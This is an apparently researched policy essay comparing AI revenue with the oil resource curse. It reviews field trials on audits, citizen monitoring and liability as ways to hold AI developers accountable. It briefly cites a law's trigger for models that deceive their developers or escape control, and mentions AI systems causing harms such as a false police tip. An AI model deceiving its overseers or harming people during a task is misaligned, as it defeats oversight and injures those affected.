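Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether states that rely on oil exports are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 10, with its oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and how democratic the country had been before. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar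 effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the idea that rulers listen to people they need, since farming employs many more people than mining for the same value of exports. The difference could also arise because money from crops mostly goes to private sellers rather than to the government.

Ross then tested whether taxation helped explain the effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Light taxation may therefore explain part of the effect, but apparently not most of it. Some specialists on the Middle East doubt that it explains even part, because heavy taxes there have provoked revolts without producing demands for democracy. Ross's measure also included taxes on company profits, so a state that relied on taxing AI companies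 would count as tax-funded. The result therefore doesn't show whether it matters that the taxpayers are workers.

He also found some evidence for repression. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and countries with higher military spending tended to be less democratic, though that second link was weak. But oil exporters didn't employ a larger share of their workforce as soldiers.

The main difficulty is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways, such as colonial history, that might explain both their oil dependence and their autocracy. Statisticians can address this with "fixed effects", which compare each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, he reported in a footnote, oil was no longer statistically significant.

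Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on that problem. They followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they thought only eight might have suffered a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate. The finding holds with fixed effects. They think the change came about because governments in developing countries nationalised their oil industries or negotiated better contracts in the 1970s.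 Before that, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits. They also point out that most of the 53 countries became more democratic, but by much less than countries without oil, which Haber and Menaldo hadn't used as a comparison.

If oil revenue lets rulers ignore their people, losing it should make them listen again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores followed the average trend among the oil producers studied. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, where the average was 37. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the gain was about 13 points. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while pro-democracy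 protests increased and elections became more competitive.

The theory predicts this sequence, and governments could hardly have chosen the year of the peak for political reasons. But something else might have happened in those countries at about the same time, and they remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Smith and Waldner, however, find in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the region's small oil principalities distort the comparison because they are the ones that survived as separate states, and that correcting for this removes the evidence for a curse. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and oil may have helped some new democracies last. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which combined the results of earlier studies, still found a negative relationship between oil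 and democracy worldwide, though one that varied considerably between regions and institutions.

On balance, oil money in government hands has probably helped some autocracies survive since about 1980, and Ross (2013) concludes the same in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. In Ross's original model, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Even Guyana's enormous recent discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics, according to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*. The countries likely to earn the most from AI include rich democracies, where the evidence from oil gives the least reason to worry.

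### How AI revenue differs from oil revenue

| Feature | Oil states since the 1970s | A state with large AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money first | Often the government, through a national oil company | Companies, unless the government owns them |
| Workers needed to produce it | Few | Few, if AI replaces most labour |
| Soldiers, police and officials | People | Possibly machines |
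| How long it lasts | Until the oil runs out or demand falls | Indefinitely |
| Customers | Mostly abroad | At home and abroad |

Oil revenue has mainly replaced taxes. Oil states have still needed people to run the ministries, guard the palace and put down protests, so we can't learn from their history what happens when a government can do without those people too. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and because oil states know they will eventually need another source of income.

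Oil, however, had no clear effect on democracy while private companies kept most of the profits, and private companies currently receive most AI revenue. If the comparison holds, AI would do little political damage of this kind until governments collected a large share of the proceeds. But the oil companies of the 1950s were mostly foreign, whereas an American AI company can lobby the government that regulates it. Any influence citizens lost might then go to the company instead of the state.

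AI companies also need customers. People who lose their wages can't buy what businesses make with AI, so those businesses might have a reason to keep people prosperous. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and very rich people could trade mostly with one another, in things such as land, energy and computing power. An economy like that has never existed at the scale of a country, so this part of the argument is speculative.

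### Voters with nothing to withhold

Some people influence governments despite having little to withhold. A farm labourer in India whose crops have failed pays little tax and can hardly threaten to strike, but Indian states with widely read newspapers and competitive elections did more to help after bad harvests. Courts can also rule for a claimant who pays no tax. If K can come from votes and court rulings, losing economic leverage need not reduce it to zero.

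Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less, though not necessarily to disappear, as governments grow more complicated and depend less on public cooperation. Votes and rulings also take effect only if other people act on them. Officials have to count the ballots, and soldiers have to obey the winner. An electorate without economic leverage might therefore do well as long as those people remained independent of the government, but it would be in serious trouble if a ruler could replace them with obedient machines. This makes automated enforcement a more direct threat to democracy than the loss of jobs or tax revenue.

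Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It has a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen and remains one of the world's most stable democracies. But it was already a stable democracy with capable officials, little corruption and a critical press when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* as finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for democracies about to receive large revenues from AI. However, by Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The Norwegian government still needs its taxpayers, so its experience can't show how a democracy would fare if it didn't need them.

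Retired people are another encouraging example. Few of them have work to withhold, but politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote at high rates, have time for politics and share an obvious interest. Economic usefulness is therefore not the only source of political strength. However, the workers who pay for those pensions also have reasons to support them, since they expect to need one themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents. A country in which almost everyone lived on a government payment would have no large group of workers to defend the payments or to resent their cost, so it isn't obvious whether recipients would be more or less secure than pensioners are now.

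Governments could also replace taxes on wages with taxes on capital, meaning the machines, software and companies that produce the income. This would protect public services but not people's leverage over the government. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a general strike would cut off all of that money. If the government shifts most of its taxes to AI companies and raises only 10% from wages, it can spend as much on its citizens as before, but a strike would threaten only that 10%. The companies that pay the other 90% would have more power to threaten the government.

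Kulveit and colleagues go further and warn that redistribution would give the state leverage over its citizens, because they would depend on it for income. The oil evidence partly supports this, since the harm appeared after governments began to collect the money themselves. But refusing to tax AI companies would leave people who had lost their wages with no income and no leverage over the state. Much depends on the rules for making the payments, since a pension that a government can't easily cut is safer than one it can cancel at will.

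### Workers' falling share of income

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) noted that corporate profits had reached a record share.

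The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure, the percentage of output that goes to workers. In the second quarter it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The two measures divide by different totals, so the difference between 52.8 and 49.6 doesn't represent a fall from one quarter to the next.

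AI can't have caused most of the decline in labor's share of US national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, who said the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was two decades before companies could buy today's AI systems. AI may have contributed to the latest falls, but the totals don't separate its effect from those of other causes.

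Workers' total pay can rise even as labour's share of national income falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 150 while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, total pay rises from 60 to 75. A person whose share of national income halves also still has one vote. Some workers have lost income and influence together, for example where a factory's closure also ended its union, but the national figure doesn't show how common that is.

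People's leverage depends on what would stop if they withdrew their cooperation, and their pay is a poor guide to that. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of American income, but Congress hurried to end their unpaid leave in 2013 because flights were late. A highly paid analyst may have almost no leverage if an AI system could take over the work tomorrow.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Better measures of citizens' political influence would be how much of a government's revenue comes from wages and how many people could halt its tax offices, courts or armed forces by refusing to work. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still provide most federal revenue, and people still staff all of those institutions.

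## Which substitutes restore the information?

Citizens who can still withhold their taxes or labour need to know when to do so. Whether they know depends on q, the chance that somebody notices, traces and reports a harm. People who suffer a harm supply some of this information without being paid. When nobody with power suffers the harm, a government can send inspectors, organise the victims to keep watch, or require companies to hire auditors and report their own accidents. Researchers have tested several of these methods in randomised trials on roads, clinics and factories. Most of the versions that governments are applying to AI are too new to have been tested this way.

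### Auditors against villagers

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compares police-patrol oversight with oversight by the people who would have to use the roads, across 608 village road projects in Java. In 2003, each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, using a government grant of about $8,800. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. A dishonest team could bill for gravel that never arrived, or for work that neighbours had done for free.

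He told a random group of villages that government auditors would definitely check their project, when the usual chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. In a separate draw, he chose villages to receive hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the team had to account for its spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and the answers were summarised at the meetings.

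To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with the amount the village reported spending.

| What Olken changed | Spending missing without it | Spending missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

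Only the audits had a clear effect. The invitations drew about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of around 40 per cent, and nearly all of them were ordinary villagers. Meetings also became more likely to discuss corruption. But only about 3 per cent of meetings took serious action, such as replacing an official or demanding the money back, and the comment forms raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points.

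The villagers as a group had much more at stake than the auditors, but each villager had very little. If 24 per cent of a typical grant disappears, the loss is about $2,100, or 84 cents for each of a village's 2,500 adults. Few people would confront a powerful neighbour over 84 cents. Wages were different, because a labourer who discovers that the team has billed for his unpaid work can demand the money for himself. The invitations reduced missing spending on labour by 14 to 22 percentage points, and the effect was smaller where more workers came from outside the village and so couldn't attend. The invitations did not reduce missing spending on materials, which made up most of the budget.

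Olken thinks the villagers lacked incentives more than information. They suspected more corruption where materials were overpriced, but their suspicions bore no relation to missing wages, so they don't seem to have known more about wages than about materials. However, their suspicions also bore no relation to missing quantities of materials, which accounted for almost all of the missing money. Anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but only an engineer can measure how much of it is in a road. A lack of information probably made it easier to steal, too.

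The effect of the comment forms in a village depended on who handed them out. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the forms had no effect on theft, and the answers were more favourable to the project, presumably because the heads gave the forms to their supporters. When schools distributed them, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, about as much as under the audits, although some of these estimates could be due to chance. Victims' reports may therefore be useful as long as the people under scrutiny can't choose who makes them.

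The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts. They rarely caught anyone stealing, and few people were prosecuted. However, they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6 per cent. So although the auditors raised q, much of K seems to have come from the voters.

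Some of the corruption may have moved into hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on an audited road than on an unaudited one. They may have been more reliable workers, though Olken thinks favouritism is more likely. Even so, he estimates that an audit, which cost about $335, left the average village and the taxpayers better off by $245 after all costs.

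### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Organising the victims seemed to work much better in Uganda. Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) studied 50 rural communities. In half of them, local organisations held meetings where residents learned how well their government clinic was performing and agreed with its staff on what each side would do to improve it. A year later, residents in those communities were monitoring the clinics more closely, the staff appeared to be working harder, and deaths among children under five had fallen by about a third.

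*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) copied this programme as closely as possible in a trial of 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households. After 20 months, residents in the treated areas weren't monitoring or using the clinics more, and their children were no less likely to die. The trial was large enough to rule out all but small effects on these outcomes. Care did improve slightly (by 0.07 standard deviations), partly because the clinics ran out of important drugs less often.

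One explanation for the gap is that Ugandan children had become much healthier. About 117 of every 1,000 died before the age of five when the first programme began in 2004, compared with 59 when the second began in 2014. Persuading parents to take a sick child to a clinic saves fewer lives once most parents already do. In the newer trial, child mortality did fall in the areas where it had been highest. It also fell in a similar trial in Sierra Leone, where 145 of every 1,000 children were dying.

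This could explain why the first programme saved more lives, but not why it produced more pressure from residents. Child mortality in Sierra Leone was even higher than in Uganda in 2004, yet the programme there didn't increase pressure on staff. Of the six settings that Raffler and colleagues compare, only the original Ugandan one shows such an increase. The original study covered only 50 communities, so chance may account for some of its result.

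Residents also had trouble with the tracing step. They could learn from a report card that their clinic was worse than the district average, but not whether the nurses were lazy or the government hadn't sent any drugs. Even if they blamed the nurses, they had no power to discipline them. Fewer than a fifth of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings, but an average of 100 people attended, which could have been enough to pressure a small clinic.

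The staff probably improved because they felt watched by someone other than the residents. The programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who had the authority to discipline staff, came to the meetings. This is weak evidence, because the officials chose which meetings to attend and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. But it agrees with the result from Java, where information had the most effect when it reached people who could punish somebody.

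### Auditors who no longer work for the polluter

Auditors don't have to suffer from a harm to report it, but they may have a reason to hide it. Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet a factory could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

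Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the trial, 233 of them came under the new rules, which changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
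- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent team repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning, and auditors knew that the chance of this was 20 per cent.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of these readings were only just below the limit, perhaps because the regulator would have paid more attention to a factory that suddenly looked very clean. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file such a false reading. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

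The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator had long been able to fine or close factories, but it could use those powers better once it had readings it could trust. The auditors' reports alone might not have revealed this improvement, because honest auditing can raise reported pollution even while actual pollution is falling.

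Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't establish how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. It is less clear whether random assignment and repeat measurements would each have worked without the other.

### Who will audit the AI companies?

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed to a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying they will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by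 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company that hires an auditor normally chooses and pays it, and the published commitments don't provide for any other arrangement. In this respect, the six companies are in the same position as Gujarat's factories before the reform.

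| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | The six AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays the auditor | The factory | A central fund | The company |
| Repeat checks by someone else | Hardly any | A random 20 per cent | Not in the commitments |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | From the second year | Not in the commitments |

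The auditors may still do honest work, because they will be examining some of the most closely watched companies in the world and a missed disaster could ruin their reputation. A company may also want to know about its own problems. But many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they stood to lose their certification. An AI auditor might also depend more on each client, since a firm that specialises in the most advanced models has only a handful of possible customers. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

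Copying the Gujarat reform would require someone other than the six companies to assign and pay the auditors, perhaps from a levy on all six. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could assign and pay the auditors if it had the legal power and the money.

Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney, but an AI auditor's findings depend on which tests it runs and which records the company lets it see. A second auditor could rerun some of the tests. In a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, the economist David Rahman proposed that whoever employs a monitor should sometimes secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. For an AI audit, that could mean planting a fake incident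 in a company's records. An auditor who missed it might also have missed real incidents.

### Laws that make developers report

Incident-reporting laws require a company to report when something goes wrong, whereas auditors look for problems on a schedule. The European Union's AI Act has one such reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, which both states call frontier models.

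| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after the company learns of it, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National regulators | EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
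| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an agency such as the police if the danger is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
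| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these duties requires anyone to tell the people who were harmed, though other laws sometimes do. European data protection law, for example, requires an organisation to tell people when a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but they can report only what they have noticed. The state exempts companies' reports from its public records law and will instead publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

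The American laws also set a high threshold. A false tip to the police or a wrongful refusal of nursing care would rarely count, because neither involves a model going out of control and injuring someone, and one person's loss falls far short of a catastrophe. The European list is broader. It includes breaches of fundamental rights, so software that unlawfully discriminated between benefit claimants could qualify. But the EU is postponing that part of the Act, so the people most like Robodebt's victims will wait longest for it to apply.

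A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In California the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that seldom searches its records will seldom face the deadline. A 15-day limit would have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal forward by about two weeks, but it would not have sped up the discovery, which took nearly eight weeks. A trucking company gained by reading its on-board computers, but an AI developer's records may show only losses to other people, which would give it less reason to search them.

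Reporting laws and audits could therefore support each other. An auditor who could search the records independently would make it riskier for a developer not to look for problems, and a legal duty to report would give the auditor a standard to check against. This would work much better if the developer couldn't replace an auditor for finding problems.

### Testimony that nobody has to answer

Some harms don't appear in any log. A family under investigation by a child welfare agency may know that its score from the agency's software reflects poverty rather than neglect, but the software records only the score. Public hearings and advisory boards are supposed to collect this kind of knowledge.

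Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2021) argue in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* that citizens report problems with public services when they think the government is likely to act, and that officials can encourage reports by acknowledging them and saying what has changed as a result. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary, *Government responsiveness boosts citizen reporting*, responsiveness increased reporting in their two field experiments. If they are right, an agency that ignores complaints will receive fewer of them, and may conclude that people are satisfied.

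Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that public bodies often record what people say about AI and then carry on as before. They examined 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials cited six meetings about their child welfare algorithm as evidence of community engagement. The county listed the participants as its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document records that the families whose data the algorithm uses took part, or that the county considered their objection to scoring poverty.

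Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents campaigned against it for years and spoke at council hearings, but the council voted in 2020 to extend the contract. In 2021 the city passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. It exempts emergencies, and the police decide what counts as one.

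Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". An agency decides in advance what kinds of comment it will record, such as concerns about data security, and has no category for the objection that it shouldn't use the system at all. Better record-keeping won't help if the categories stay the same.

Pandey and Saxena think Oakland, California, partly escaped the trap. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a recommendation from the city's Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. They identify four features that the other cases lacked. The law already gave outsiders a way to stop a proposal before any particular consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, and the police had to justify the technology and report on its use every year. They conclude more generally that outsiders need authority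 that the agency can't take away.

Three cases can't establish this. Oakland also had an organised campaign with legal expertise, which might have restrained the police even under a weaker law. The Detroit evidence includes a radio station's account of the council vote, which doesn't reliably show what the official record left out. Officials can also hear an objection and reasonably reject it. One Detroit councillor argued that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool, and some residents presumably agreed.

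Oakland's commission also has less power than "binding authority" suggests. The council must consider its recommendations but can still approve a technology the commission opposes. The commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A campaign group, Secure Justice, sued the city over documents the commission had requested but not received, claiming that the ordinance already entitled the commission to them. Pandey and Saxena recommend public funding for independent reviewers, which might at least pay for someone to keep requesting such documents.

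## Which substitutes restore the incentive?

Information changes a decision only if somebody loses by ignoring it. Australian officials kept using averaging even though they knew it produced false debts, and Gujarat's auditors reported honestly only after their pay stopped depending on the factories. A government can give people a stronger reason to prevent a known harm by making them bear more of it, which raises s in the rule B > sC + qK, or by threatening them with a larger penalty, which raises K. Neither has much effect on a company that can avoid paying.

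### Polluters who can walk away

The owners of a corporation can generally lose no more than they invested in it, however much it owes. This limited liability also protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. Cleaning up one of America's most contaminated sites costs $43 million on average. If the subsidiary responsible has only $10 million in assets and the parent owes nothing more, the parent bears less than a quarter of the cost.

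Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's toxic waste. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that ordinary control was not enough and that a parent was generally liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in about half the country and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference to test whether protected companies polluted more.

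They followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants cut back by 15 to 17 per cent on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution. They weren't producing more or employing more people.

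The increase in emissions came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up. This fits the theory, because the parent of a solvent subsidiary still loses money when the subsidiary pays. Akey and Appel also found that the increase came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk. Plants report their own emissions, but regulators penalise false reports, not high ones, so plants had little reason to lie. A change in enforcement is harder to rule out. Regulators may have stopped pursuing nearly bankrupt subsidiaries once they could no longer collect from the parents, and plants may have been responding partly to that.

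### Texas makes oil producers post a bond

An oil company is supposed to plug a well with cement when the well stops producing, because an unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, so a small Texas producer could save money by closing down and leaving the state to do it. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of its fines for oil and gas violations, usually because the company had gone out of business.

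A law passed in 2001 required every producer to post a bond. Most bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer left a mess behind. Insurers charged more to companies with weak finances or bad safety records, so a risky producer with five wells might pay $2,475 a year and a safe one $330. An insurer that had to pay the state could also demand the money back from the producer, so the bond didn't relieve the producer of the cost as ordinary insurance would.

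Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended only on when it had first registered, so Boomhower could compare producers that already needed a bond with similar producers that didn't need one yet. The estimates reported here come from an earlier version of the study in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015).

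| Outcome | Change after the bond rule |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | An extra 6% left within a year, about 65% more than usual |
| Oil output of the smallest 80% of producers | About 4% lower |
| Oil output of the largest 20% | No clear change |
| Departing producers that left wells unplugged | About half as many |
| Violations of water protection rules, per well | 14 to 19% lower |
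| Blowouts, per well being drilled | 44 to 67% lower |

The producers that left had broken environmental rules 42 per cent more often per well than those that stayed. The rule worked partly by removing the worst companies, but blowouts also fell by an estimated 62 per cent among the producers that remained. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small producers and hardly changed among large ones, which already had plenty to lose.

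The evidence on which companies left is stronger than the evidence that environmental outcomes improved. Blowouts and abandoned wells are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the rule with several years after it, and other things may have changed over that time. He found no other new Texas regulation that would explain the improvement, and blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana did not drop suddenly as they did in Texas.

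The bonds improved behaviour even though they fell far short of the cost of plugging wells. A producer with more than 100 wells needed a bond of only $250,000, or less than $2,500 a well, whereas the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* puts the cost of plugging one at $20,000 to $40,000. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 Texas wells had no owner. The GAO, which audits government spending for Congress, also judged 84 per cent of the federal bonds it could link to wells to be too small.

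Regulators may also be less willing to enforce the rules against a company whose liabilities exceed what it can pay. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes large energy companies selling their dirtiest assets to operators that can't afford to clean them up. Regulators then go easy on these operators, because if they went bankrupt, taxpayers would have to pay to clean up the wells.

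### Damage too large to pay for

An AI company could cause far more damage than an oil well. The law professor Gabriel Weil observes in an essay for Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent twice that much expected harm.

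Weil proposes three changes to American law in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Victims must now usually prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts don't treat the decision to build the system as such a failure. One change would replace this rule with strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Another would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems' capabilities are.

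His most unusual proposal is to charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, because no company could pay $1 trillion afterwards. When a similar fault causes a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, to cover the expected harm that the company would otherwise not pay for. Suppose the company in the example has a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller accident like this each year.

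| What the company must pay | Its expected cost of the catastrophe risk, per year |
|---|---|
| All the damage, if that were possible | $1 billion |
| Damage up to its own value | $100 million |
| The same, with $50 billion of compulsory insurance at a fair price | $150 million |
| Damage up to its own value, plus $9 billion in punitive damages for each small accident | $1 billion |

Insurance does little here because no insurer could cover $1 trillion either. Weil also values it because a developer would have to persuade a more cautious company to insure a model before training or releasing it. That could restrain executives who underestimate the danger.

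The punitive damages depend on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. If the chance of a small accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, each one would have to cost the company $900 billion, nine times its value. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with catastrophes that give no warning. He also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk in place, so he would set the damages according to how closely the two are connected. A court would have to estimate both that connection and the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

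Critics also point out that victims must still show what caused the harm. Weil thinks many AI harms, unlike those from greenhouse gases, will be traceable to a particular system. That seems right when a user has a transcript of a chatbot conversation, but the police in Philadelphia could hardly have traced the false murder tip to Anthropic.

Liability may also discourage useful products, because a developer that pays for all the harm its product causes still collects only part of the benefit. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo document an example in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about a third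 relative to those for other medical devices. A developer that sells one general model to thousands of industries might likewise refuse customers in medicine, where a lawsuit could cost far more than the sale earned.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. The Texas results suggest that liability and regulation can work together, because the bonds enforced rules that regulators had already written.

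### What the law requires in late 2026

Neither American nor European law has gone as far as Weil proposes. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled while states passed their own laws. California's incident-reporting law limits fines to $1 million per violation, a trivial K for a company worth hundreds of billions, and doesn't itself let victims sue. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one kind of accountability sink, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

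Courts have been willing to hold companies responsible for their chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund policy. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and treated its app as a product for that purpose. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the product was defective.

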